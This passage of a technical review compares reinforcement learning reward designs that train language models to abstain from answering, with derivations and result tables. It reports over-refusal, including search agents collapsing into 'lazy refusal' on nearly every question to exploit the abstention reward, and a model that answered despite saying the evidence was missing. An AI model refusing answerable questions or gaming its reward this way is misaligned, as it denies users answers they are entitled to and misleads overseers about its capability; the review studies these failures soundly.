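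The size of r does matter once the group contains a correct answer. With r = 0.05, one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers have these advantages:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 2.64 |
| Abstention | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.40 |

The abstention now has a negative advantage, but a small one compared with the 2.65 it gets when every answer is wrong. If r = 0.05 and the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, answering and abstaining earn the same average reward. But all seven attempts are wrong 70% of the time, so the abstention's average advantage is about 1.8. With one abstention in a group of eight, that average stays positive until the model's chance of being right reaches about 24%, well above the 5% at which the average rewards are equal. These numbers come from the formula and are not a published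 explanation of any of the results below.

### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the simplest three-valued reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer) with a two-valued reward that gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers. The two-valued reward always gives an abstention and a wrong answer in the same group the same advantage, so training can't favour the abstention over the wrong answer.

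They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table shows the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order, averaged over the four test sets. The abstention shares are calculated from the other two.

| Model and setting | Untrained | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
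|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 38 / 54 / 8% | 52 / 48 / 0% | 44 / 19 / 37% |
| Llama, without documents | 32 / 53 / 15% | 37 / 63 / 0% | 31 / 21 / 49% |
| Qwen, with documents | 39 / 47 / 15% | 48 / 50 / 2% | 38 / 15 / 48% |
| Qwen, without documents | 23 / 61 / 16% | 29 / 71 / 1% | 19 / 13 / 69% |

The two-valued reward gave the most correct answers and nearly eliminated abstention. For Llama with documents, switching to the three-valued reward led to about 29 fewer wrong answers and 8 fewer correct ones per 100 questions. Retrieval made the trained models abstain less, as expected if the documents supply some of the answers.

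The losses were largest on MuSiQue, whose documents often lack part of the evidence. Llama with documents answered 15.0% of MuSiQue questions correctly under the three-valued reward and 26.1% under the two-valued one. So under the three-valued reward, it abstained on at least some questions that training could have taught it to answer. Wei and colleagues did not label the contexts as sufficient or insufficient, so their results don't give a rate of correct abstention.

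On hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. This is good evidence that it learned to avoid guessing when it was unlikely to be right, but questions chosen this way can't show whether it also abstains on questions it could answer.

A separate test used CRAG's comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger. A blind guess is right about half the time, which is the break-even point, so the reward gives no incentive to abstain. After training, the model abstained on 14.6% of these questions, only slightly more than the 10.7% before. Its wrong answers still fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, mostly because it answered more questions correctly.

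### Is zero the right reward?

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 with wrong answers still at −1. These are the results on CRAG with documents, with correct answers calculated from the published figures:

| Abstention reward | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
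| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 works best, based on a "truthfulness" score that subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones. But that score also gives abstentions 0, so the model with the 0 reward was trained to maximise exactly that score. If an abstention were worth half a point in use, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. The experiment shows that the reward controls how cautious the model is, but the best value depends on how much wrong answers and abstentions harm the organisation that uses it.

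A more elaborate version labelled questions as unknown in advance if none of 256 sampled answers was correct, and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on them. This lowered wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3% with the two-valued reward, but made results with the three-valued reward slightly worse overall. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to labels that stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes in training.

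Under the plain three-valued reward, the incentive to abstain adjusts automatically to the current model. An abstention has a positive advantage if the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones, and a negative advantage if it contains fewer. Abstention can therefore be favoured even when the group includes a correct answer. With one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is about 0.9. Wei and colleagues describe any group with a correct answer as one that penalises abstention, which is only approximately true.

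### Raising the reward step by step

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of rewards for abstaining, using questions without documents. They added an "I don't know" option to four-option medical exam questions, kept the reward for wrong answers at −1, and trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the results mean little.

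| Abstention reward | Answering pays above | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

The break-even formula explains much of this. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never beats guessing when the reward for abstaining is −0.5. Neither model abstained at that reward.

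The difference between the models at higher rewards probably reflects their accuracy. If a model couldn't distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, its chance of being right would be the same on all of them, and its best policy would be to answer everything or nothing. Without the "I don't know" option, Granite had answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, which is just below the 50% threshold at r = 0 and far below the 65% threshold at r = 0.3. Qwen's 67.5% was above both. Granite could make the distinction to some extent, since at r = 0 it was right on about 70% of the questions it still answered. But this ability was weak, so a small increase in the reward took it from almost never abstaining to almost always abstaining.

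The right reward therefore depends on the model. A developer who trained Granite with the reward of 0.3 that suited Qwen would get a model that answers no questions.

### A model that never abstains can't learn to

GRPO reinforces only responses that appear in its samples. If a model abstains with probability q, a group of eight includes at least one abstention with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸. When q is 0, the abstention reward has no effect, however large it is.

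Jha and colleagues encountered this problem with open-ended mathematics questions. Before reinforcement learning, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of them. At that rate, about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model answered 66% of the questions correctly and 34% incorrectly, and abstained on none.

Their remedy was to start with supervised fine-tuning in which 30% of the answers were replaced at random by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 39% of the questions and answered 26% incorrectly. However, it answered only 35% correctly, little more than half the share that the model without fine-tuning got right. In another version, "I don't know" replaced the answers to questions that Granite had got wrong, as in R-Tuning. With an abstention reward of 0, that version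 abstained too often, on 96.1% of the mathematics questions.

*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the missing abstentions during reinforcement learning. The experiments use number puzzles that need no documents, such as combining a list of numbers to reach a target, and the same three-valued reward as TruthRL. Whenever the model gives a wrong answer, the method keeps the reasoning up to that answer, replaces the answer with a refusal, and has the model summarise what it tried. The training data then includes both the rewritten response, which earns 0, and the wrong one, which earns −1.

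This also creates a learning signal where there was none. If eight answers are all wrong, each earns −1, so their advantages are zero. When the eight refusals are added, the refusals have an advantage of 1 and the wrong answers have an advantage of −1.

With the reward alone, Qwen3-8B refused 0.5% of the puzzles, and raising the refusal reward from 0 to 0.5 changed this only to 0.6%. With the rewritten attempts, it refused 37.2%, and its share of correct answers was 61.0% instead of 62.7%. Guan and colleagues say the reward alone failed because the model rarely refused during training. That may be only part of the reason, since they report that the 8B model refused 13.9% before training, and the larger Qwen3-14B rose from 7.9% to 24.6% with the reward alone.

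### Search agents that stop answering

A search agent can avoid a long search by abstaining immediately. *To Answer or to Abstain* examines how this affects training and proposes AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in groups of 16 and tested it on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-step questions.

Reinforcement learning began either with the ordinary Qwen model ("from scratch") or with that model after it had learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b ("cold start"). The first baseline gave correct answers a reward of 1, wrong answers 0, and every abstention one fixed reward.

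| Abstention reward | From scratch: correct | From scratch: abstained | Cold start: correct | Cold start: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.2 | 0% | 92.1% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| 0.4 | not tested | not tested | 46.9% | 33.8% |
| 0.8 | not tested | not tested | 42.6% | 44.1% |

When trained from scratch with a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the model abstained on nearly every question. By the break-even formula, it should have answered any question it had a better than 5% chance of getting right, and the same model learned to answer 49.3% of questions correctly when abstaining earned nothing. The paper attributes the collapse to "lazy refusal", since abstaining takes much less effort than a multi-step search.

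Group normalisation is another possible explanation. In a group of 16 with one abstention and 15 wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, whether r is 0.05 or 0.8. AWA-RL's training recipe also rewards good citations, but normalises the answer reward separately from the citation rewards. If the baselines used the same recipe, a small abstention reward also gave them the same advantage as a large one in such a group.

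However, normalisation can't be the only cause. Under GRPO, TruthRL's scores of 1, 0 and −1 are equivalent to 1, 0.5 and 0, so its abstention reward is ten times as high as the one that caused the collapse. Yet TruthRL's models still answered most questions when they had documents. A likely difference is how often the model succeeds early in training. TruthRL's models received their documents with the question, while a search agent has to learn to write queries and format its answer before it gets many questions right. Until then, most groups contain no correct answer, so any abstention gets the highest reward in its group. The cold start fits this explanation because it teaches the model to search before abstentions are rewarded.

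### Adding unanswerable questions

The second baseline kept the ordinary right-or-wrong reward but mixed unanswerable questions into the training data.

| Unanswerable training questions | From scratch: correct | From scratch: abstained | Cold start: correct | Cold start: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 55.1% | 0.4% |
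| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 55.7% | 1.8% |

When the model was trained from scratch, raising the share of unanswerable training questions from 10% to 20% increased abstention almost fivefold, and at 30% the model abstained on over half of the test questions. After a cold start, the same 30% produced only 1.8% abstention. The searches the model imitated in the cold start had all ended in answers, so it probably abstained too rarely in later training for the unanswerable questions to reinforce abstention.

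The paper describes the cold-started model as overconfident. But all the test questions have known answers, so a low abstention rate on them could also mean that the model learned to abstain only on unanswerable questions. Either way, a developer needs to consider the model's earlier training when choosing the proportion of unanswerable questions.

The researchers also tried adding abstentions to the searches the model learned to imitate, without reinforcement learning. The abstention rate stayed between 10.7% and 13.1% whether abstentions made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples.

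### AWA-RL's reward

AWA-RL gives each question its own abstention reward, so that abstaining earns more on questions the model usually gets wrong. It calculates the reward in three steps:

1. Before this training, an agent trained without abstention attempts each question several times. Its share of correct answers is the estimate pᵢ, with a minimum of 0.05.
2. The method raises the estimate to a power γ between 0 and 1, which the paper calls the "courage" factor. The base reward for abstaining is 1 − pᵢ^γ.
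3. In training, a penalty or bonus adjusts the base reward if the model abstains more or less often than expected across a batch of questions.

A smaller γ raises the estimate, which lowers the abstention reward. For a question with an estimate of 0.3, the base reward is 0.70 when γ = 1 and 0.21 when γ = 0.2.

Without the batch adjustment, and if the model's chance of being right is still p, answering pays when

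p > 1 − p^γ.

With γ = 1, the break-even point is 0.5. With γ = 0.2, it is about 0.245, because 0.245^0.2 ≈ 0.755 and the two add up to 1. The paper instead compares p^γ with 1 − p^γ, which treats the raised estimate, p^γ, as the model's real chance of success. That would put the break-even point for γ = 0.2 at about 3%, below the minimum estimate of 5%, so the model would have no reason to abstain on any question. It did abstain on many, although the batch adjustment may account for some of them.

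For the batch adjustment, the expected abstention rate μ is the average of 1 − pᵢ^γ over the batch. If the actual rate is m, the relative excess is E = (m − μ)/μ. When E is positive, the method subtracts

(E/E_max) × (base reward + 1),

where E_max is the excess if the model abstained on everything. When E is negative, it subtracts E × (1 − base reward), which increases the reward. Suppose the expected rate is 20% and the base reward is 0.21. If the model abstains on 60% of the batch, the reward falls to −0.39. If it abstains on 10%, the reward rises to 0.61. The method smooths these changes over successive batches and applies them in steps, so that random variation doesn't constantly change the reward.

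Because of group normalisation, the penalty has to push the reward for abstaining below zero. With one abstention and 15 wrong answers, reducing the abstention's reward from 0.21 to 0.01 would leave its advantage at 3.9. Once the reward is negative, the abstention scores below the wrong answers and its advantage becomes −3.9.

### What AWA-RL achieved

These are the results after a cold start, averaged over the three test sets. The break-even points leave out the batch adjustment, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the other figures.

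| γ | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
| 0.2 | 24.5% | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| 0.125 | 19% | 54.5% | 33.0% | 12.5% | 62.8% |
| Abstentions earn 0 | 0% | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |

The paper's preferred setting is γ = 0.2, which has the highest harmonic mean of precision and accuracy. Compared with giving abstentions no reward, this setting raised precision from 0.559 to 0.662 and lowered accuracy from 0.552 to 0.529. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer correct ones.

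A fairer comparison is with a model given the same cold start and a constant reward of 0.2, which answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly. AWA-RL with γ = 0.25 did better on both counts, at 50.9% and 26.6%. So adjusting the reward to each question seems to help, but the gain over a constant reward is much smaller than the gain over no reward.

Training from scratch with AWA-RL avoided the collapse. With γ = 0.2, the model answered 45.9% of the questions correctly and abstained on 24.6%. Its precision was 59.1%, compared with 50.0% when abstentions earned nothing. The share of correct answers also fell further, by 3.4 points instead of 2.3.

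The results differed greatly between test sets, which the averages don't show. After a cold start with γ = 0.2, the model abstained on 34.1% of questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 13.7% in MuSiQue, although it answered MuSiQue less accurately. Correct answers fell from 59.1% to 50.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and hardly changed on MuSiQue. If the model abstained more often when it was less likely to be right, one would expect more abstentions on MuSiQue.

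### Rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also trains search agents but estimates difficulty during training instead of beforehand. An abstention earns 0.5 only if none of the eight responses in its group is correct, and otherwise earns nothing.

This condition lowers the break-even point. If wrong answers earn 0 and the seven other responses all attempt the question, an abstention earns 0.5 × (1 − p)⁷ on average. That exceeds p only if p is below about 0.15, whereas an unconditional reward of 0.5 would favour abstaining up to p = 0.5. The break-even point rises as the model abstains more, because fewer attempts remain that could show the question is answerable. It is 0.33 with only one other attempt, and returns to 0.5 if the rest of the group abstains. This too is a derivation, but it suggests how abstaining could lead the model to abstain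 even more.

Liu and colleagues found that the condition alone was not enough, and they added three safeguards:

- Early in training, the abstention reward is off, except when the model abstains on fewer than 5% of questions. It comes fully into force once accuracy on a validation set stops improving.
- The reward stays off for a question if the group's responses contain at least four different answers, because the model may still be exploring.
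- In the later stage, if a group contains no correct answer, the system samples again up to twice, until it gets a correct answer or an abstention. This makes it more likely that a model that seldom abstains will produce an abstention to reinforce.

They tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5-3B, with averages over four sets of multi-step questions:

| Version | Correct | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
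| Full method | 44.8% | 16.8% | 52.8% |
| Reward not switched off for varied answers | 43.3% | 20.4% | 52.0% |
| Also not switched off early in training | 37.8% | 35.2% | 56.0% |
| 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6% | 53.1% | 62.4% |

The timing of the reward mattered more than the check for varied answers. With Qwen2.5-14B, the abstention rate fell from 20% to 5% in the first 60 steps while the model learned to search, then rose to over 25% after the reward took effect. AWA-RL's cold start serves a similar purpose, but it uses a separate round of imitation training and needs a stronger model to supply the searches.

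On Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues compared their method with GRPO that rewarded only correct answers. Their method raised average precision across the four test sets from 51.7% to 57.8% and lowered average accuracy from 51.7% to 50.5%. Unlike the AWA-RL model, theirs abstained most on MuSiQue, its hardest test set, where it declined to answer about 24% of questions. Its scores are not directly comparable with AWA-RL's, because the two teams used different training questions, test sets and judges.

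AWA-RL needs an extra pass over the training questions to estimate the model's success rates, which become outdated as the model improves. BAPO's estimates are always current, but they rest on at most eight responses, or a few more after resampling. A model that is right 10% of the time will fail seven attempts in a row almost half the time, and BAPO then treats the question as beyond the model's ability.

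### Changing the advantage instead of the reward

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, by Gul and colleagues (2025), which first teaches a model to call a search tool for questions it can't answer and then replaces the search with an abstention. The model learns to recognise the limits of its memory, but not to judge whether retrieved documents are sufficient.

Pan and colleagues' own method starts from TruthRL's three-valued reward but gives abstention a higher reward on harder questions. Their preferred abstention reward is 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the responses in a group that attempt the question. It ranges from 1 if every attempt fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds.

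Using this reward directly can shrink a correct answer's advantage, because changing one reward in a group changes the mean and standard deviation used to normalize all of them. Suppose a group has one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. If abstaining earns 0, the correct answer's advantage is 2.12. Under the new reward, abstaining earns 0.67 because p̂ is 1/6, and the correct answer's advantage falls to 1.54. The model therefore learns less from a rare success on a hard question. In Pan and colleagues' test, this version lowered accuracy from 67.07% to 66.31% and barely changed the quality of abstention.

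They therefore calculate the advantages with the original reward, then add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantages of abstentions only. The break-even point stays at p̂ = one half, because an abstention's original advantage and the added term are both positive below that value and negative above it. The method thus strengthens the incentives that TruthRL's reward already creates.

The gain was small on the paper's main measure, an F1 score that combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The method beat the plain three-valued reward on 17 of 31 test sets, with average accuracy almost unchanged (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result comes from a single training run, so a margin of 17 to 14 could easily be chance. A smaller adjustment of 0.3 × (1 − 2p̂) made both abstention and accuracy much worse. That is hard to explain if the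 full adjustment helps, and it suggests that training runs vary a lot.

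## Can the reward check the model's judgement of the evidence?

If the context contains only the web-server passage and the model answers "CERN", TruthRL's reward gives the answer the full point, although the model should abstain under the context-only standard. To reward abstention instead, developers have to label each training context as sufficient or insufficient and base the reward on whether the model's judgement matches the label.

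### Rewarding answers and citations alone

Rewarding the model for citing the right passages does not fill this gap. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effective and Transparent RAG*, introduced ARENA, which trains a model to list the passages it relies on, explain its reasoning and give a short answer. The reward adds up four parts:

- 1 point for the correct format.
- 1 point for an answer that matches the known one.
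- 1 point for listing exactly the supporting passages, or half a point for a partial match.
- A bonus of 10 points if the response earns full marks on all three.

A complete response earns 13 points, while a correct answer that cites only one of two supporting passages earns 2.5. No part of the reward covers missing evidence. The model trained on three multi-step question sets that supply 10 or 20 paragraphs with each question, so it practised finding evidence among distractors but not noticing when it was missing. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that ARENA may do worse when critical evidence is missing.

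ARENA works well on the task it rewards. It raised the share of MuSiQue questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered with an exact match from 25.2% to 40.0%. But Zhao and colleagues, who used ARENA as a baseline for GRACE, found that it made models abstain less. They trained Qwen3-4B with ARENA's code and data and tested it on questions for which a search had missed the evidence. Training lowered its abstention rate from 60.8% to 38.7% on HotpotQA and from 42.2% to 20.7% on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. ARENA's released Llama-3.1-8B model abstained on none of the 204 HotpotQA questions without evidence, while the original Llama model abstained on 89.2%. The models used different prompt templates, which may account for some of the gap, but every prompt included a worked example of a refusal.

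In an example from the ARENA paper, a model trained with rewards only for format and correct answers had to name the political party of a Kansas official. It wrote that the references did not give this information, then answered "Democratic" anyway. The references did give it, and the right answer was "Republican". Even if the information had been missing, the reward would have given the model no reason to abstain.

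### GRACE's reward

GRACE makes the verdict part of the response. If the model judges the context sufficient, it quotes the supporting sentences in an evidence block and then answers. If it judges the context insufficient, it writes a no-evidence block, in which it falls back on its own knowledge, and then gives either its best answer or "unknown". The reward has three stages:

1. A response in the correct format earns 0.5. Any other response earns 0, and scoring stops.
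2. Choosing the right block for the context earns another 1. After a wrong choice, scoring stops at 0.5.
3. If the model correctly chose the evidence block, it also earns a content score, α × (quote overlap) + β × (answer overlap).

The overlaps compare the model's quote and answer with the known ones using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The weights α and β set how much the quote and the answer count.

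For the question about Room 404, the rewards would be:

| Context | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| CERN passage | Quotes the passage and answers "CERN" | 1.5 + a high content score |
| CERN passage | Quotes the wrong sentence and answers "MIT" | 1.5 + a low content score |
| CERN passage | No-evidence block, then "CERN" | 0.5 |
| Web-server passage | Evidence block, then "CERN" | 0.5 |
| Web-server passage | No-evidence block, then any answer | 1.5 |

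The main difference from TruthRL is in the fourth row, where "CERN" is correct but the claim to have found evidence for it is false. In the last row, the reward does not depend on the answer, so that the model gains nothing from memorised facts.

In GRACE, Zhao and colleagues count a warning that the evidence is missing as a correct abstention, even if the model then offers an answer. A developer who wants answers based only on the retrieved context would have to hide whatever follows a no-evidence block.

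### When the evidence block pays

Suppose the model thinks a context is sufficient with probability s, and let c be the content score it expects if the context is indeed sufficient. For a correctly formatted response, the expected rewards are:

- evidence block: 0.5 + s(1 + c)
- no-evidence block: 0.5 + (1 − s)

The evidence block pays more when s(1 + c) > 1 − s, which simplifies to

s > 1/(2 + c).

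The threshold is 50% if the model expects no content score and 33% if it expects a score of 1. The reward thus favours answering in doubtful cases, and more strongly when the model expects to answer well. Unlike the p in the break-even formula for outcome rewards, s depends only on what the context contains.

These thresholds compare average rewards, but GRACE trains with a variant of GRPO that normalises rewards within each group. Suppose a group has eight responses to one sufficient context, four with each block, and all four evidence blocks get the same content score. The evidence responses then have an advantage of 1 and the others −1, whether c is 0.1 or 1. The signs are reversed for an insufficient context. The content score cancels out and the threshold returns to 50%, so the preference for answering is probably weaker in training than the formula suggests.

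The original training algorithm discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples replacements, but Zhao and colleagues left out this step because their content scores vary continuously. That reason does not apply to insufficient contexts, which have no content score. If all eight responses to such a context wrongly use the evidence block, each earns 0.5 and the model gets no signal to change.

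### GRACE's results

Zhao and colleagues trained separate models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions and 2,593 QASPER questions. In the main test, semantic search supplied three passages per question, and a question counted as unanswerable if the search missed the marked evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the responses. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, then the share of answerable questions it answered correctly.

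| Model | QASPER: abstained / correct | HotpotQA: abstained / correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 42.23% / 78.83% | 60.78% / 89.53% |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 67.33% / 62.25% | 44.12% / 84.12% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.90% / 74.25% | 66.18% / 91.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 30.68% / 70.58% | 89.22% / 27.36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 62.95% / 62.75% | 50.49% / 87.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 74.50% / 70.08% | 44.61% / 88.85% |

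On QASPER, Qwen abstained correctly on 82 more of the 251 unanswerable questions after training, but answered 55 fewer of the 1,200 answerable ones correctly. Poor search results don't explain all of that loss. When the researchers supplied all the supporting passages, the trained model answered 76.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 83.6% for the untrained one. On HotpotQA, the trained model made 11 more correct abstentions and gave 6 more correct answers. Those differences are small, and each result comes from a single training run.

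Training halved Llama's abstention rate on HotpotQA but raised its share of right outcomes across all 500 questions from 52.6% to 70.8%. The untrained model answered only 27.36% of the answerable questions correctly, so it was probably refusing most questions whatever the context contained. SFT did slightly better, at 72.4%, so the elaborate reward had no advantage over imitation for this model and dataset.

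For Qwen, GRACE clearly beat SFT on both datasets, but the reward may not be the only reason. The SFT targets contained only the block and the answer, with a fixed sentence for every insufficient context, while the models trained with GRACE reasoned about the passages before choosing a block. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SFT did worse because its targets lacked reasoning. A fairer comparison would also include SFT on examples with reasoning.

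Models trained as search agents were worse at judging whether the evidence was sufficient. On HotpotQA, averaged over several retrievers, they were right about 70% of the time, compared with 83.7% for GRACE's Qwen model. Zhao and colleagues blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. However, these agents can normally search again, and the researchers gave them a single turn and counted a request for another search as an abstention.

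### Which parts of the reward mattered

Two ablations on HotpotQA changed GRACE's content score. One replaced ROUGE-L with an exact-match test, which gives no credit for a partly correct quote.

| Version | Abstained correctly | Answered correctly | Overlap of quotes with the marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.18% | 91.55% | 70.36% |
| Exact match instead of ROUGE-L | 62.75% | 92.57% | 21.82% |
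| Equal weights for quote and answer | 56.37% | 89.19% | 60.79% |

With exact matching, the quotes became much worse, while the verdicts and answers hardly changed. A model can therefore choose the right block and answer correctly without quoting the supporting sentences that a user needs to check the answer.

The lower abstention rate with equal weights is harder to explain, because insufficient contexts have no content score. The weights could affect abstention indirectly, by changing the reward the model can expect for choosing the evidence block, or the difference of 20 questions could come from variation between training runs. Neither ablation removed the reward for choosing the right block. The comparison with ARENA comes closest to testing that reward, but ARENA also used different training data.

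Changing the training data also affected the quotes. When the contexts came from a single retriever, quote overlap fell to 59.67% and correct abstention to 62.25%. The crude construction with randomly chosen distractors lowered quote overlap to 45.43%.

### Treating a refusal as the correct answer

Rajapakse and de Rijke also label every training context, but they don't reward the verdict separately. They treat their refusal code as the correct answer whenever the supporting documents are missing. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of the group average that GRPO uses.

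The correctness term adds φ for a correct response and subtracts φ for an incorrect one. φ grows from 3 to 7 between training steps 100 and 800, so that the model can explore early on and faces stricter grading later. The rest of the reward consists of:

- a relevance margin, explained below
- a score for general writing quality from a separate reward model
- 1 point added for the correct format or subtracted for a wrong one
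- a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

If s is again the probability that the context is sufficient, and a is the model's chance of answering a sufficient context correctly, answering is the correct response with probability s × a and refusing with probability 1 − s. Leaving aside the other terms, answering pays when

s > 1/(1 + a).

The size of φ cancels out, so the growing schedule gives correctness more weight against the other terms without changing this threshold. If a is 0.5, the model should refuse unless it is at least 67% sure that the evidence is there. With an expected content score of 0.5, GRACE's threshold would be lower, at 40%, because GRACE rewards a correct verdict even if the answer is wrong. Under this reward, the model gets no credit for recognising sufficient evidence unless it also answers correctly, which encourages a weak model to refuse.

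Park and colleagues give 1 point for answering correctly when the context is sufficient or abstaining when it is insufficient, and 0 otherwise, which leads to the same threshold. They call over-abstention a predictable failure of this design, because the model only has to abstain to get the point on an insufficient context, but on a sufficient one it must both judge the context sufficient and answer correctly. They add distractors to sufficient contexts to counter this.

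### What the relevance term changed

The relevance margin in Rajapakse and de Rijke's reward is

Rel(question, reasoning) − max Rel(question, document),

where Rel is a score from RankLLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters that rates how relevant a text is to a question. The margin is positive only if the model's written reasoning scores higher than every single document. The aim is to reward reasoning that combines several documents. The table compares training with and without this term, averaging over the four question sets.

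| | Untrained | Without relevance term | With relevance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Wrong refusals, supporting documents only | 9.94% | 35.88% | 28.22% |
| Wrong refusals, distractors added | 16.98% | 46.93% | 36.27% |
| Correct answers, supporting documents only | 43.1% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
| Correct answers, distractors added | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |

Training without the relevance term almost eliminated unsupported answers, but the model also refused more than a third of the answerable questions. Adding the term lowered correct refusals by 4.3 points. But with supporting documents alone, it also cut wrong refusals by 7.7 points and raised correct answers by 5.9 points. With distractors, correct answers rose by 9.4 points. The full method still refused almost three times as many answerable questions as the untrained model.

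The formula suggests that the trade-off arises because reasoning that states an answer is likely to seem more relevant to the question than reasoning that says the documents don't contain one. The term would therefore favour answering, which seems to counterbalance the pressure to refuse. But RankLLaMA compares the reasoning only with the question, not with the documents, so fluent but invented reasoning could also score above every distractor. Rajapakse and de Rijke did not evaluate the quality of the reasoning, and they caution that errors by the scoring models could encourage unwanted behaviour.

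StrategyQA accounts for much of the over-refusal. With supporting documents alone, the full method wrongly refused 54.58% of StrategyQA questions but only 8.76% of those in BeerQA, its training dataset. StrategyQA questions often need reasoning steps that the documents don't state, so some of these refusals may be defensible if the model must rely strictly on the documents. The StrategyQA figures with distractors also look unreliable, because the full method reportedly refused 85.58% of the questions and answered 34.5% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. Without StrategyQA, the average rate of wrong refusals with distractors is 16.9% for the untrained model, 31.9% for the method without the relevance term and 19.8% for the full method. On those three datasets, the full method came close to the untrained model's rate while raising correct refusals from 63% to 87%.

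Both trained versions used the same growing correctness term, so the experiment doesn't show whether the schedule helped.

### Ground-GRPO

The rewards described so far are for short answers. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to longer answers with citations. Its method, Ground-GRPO, uses questions and documents from Trust-Align and trains the model in two stages, first on 300 answerable questions and then on 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable.

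In both stages, the model earns up to 2 points for its format. Each statement that contains a known answer earns 0.5, plus another 0.5 if its citations are correct or minus 0.5 if they aren't. The second stage adds a refusal reward:

| Question | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.5, plus the answer and citation rewards | 0 |
| Unanswerable | 0 | Up to 1 |

The reward for a correct refusal depends on how closely its wording matches a standard sentence. Let s be the probability that the question is answerable, and e the expected answer and citation reward if it is. Answering then has a higher expected reward than refusing when s > 1/(1.5 + e). One correct, properly cited statement makes e equal to 1, which puts the threshold at 40%. If the citation is bad, e is 0 and the threshold rises to 67%, so a model that cites poorly has more reason to refuse.

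This link between citations and refusals may help explain an ablation by Sim and colleagues. When they removed the penalty for bad citations, Qwen3-8B's refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 67.96% to 22.78%, exactly the score of a model that answers every question. Removing the penalty had little effect on the refusals of the smaller Qwen3-4B, and they conclude that larger models are more sensitive to it. But Qwen3-4B already answered at least 98% of the questions in each test set with the penalty in place, so its refusals could hardly fall further.

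Among the models that answered without writing out their reasoning first, only Qwen3-8B learned to refuse selectively from Ground-GRPO alone. The rates below are calculated from its published refusal scores and the share of questions it answered. They compare Ground-GRPO alone with SFT on about 10,000 Trust-Align examples.

| Test set | Ground-GRPO: correct abstention | Ground-GRPO: over-refusal | SFT: correct abstention | SFT: over-refusal |
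|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 50% | 18% | 53% | 21% |
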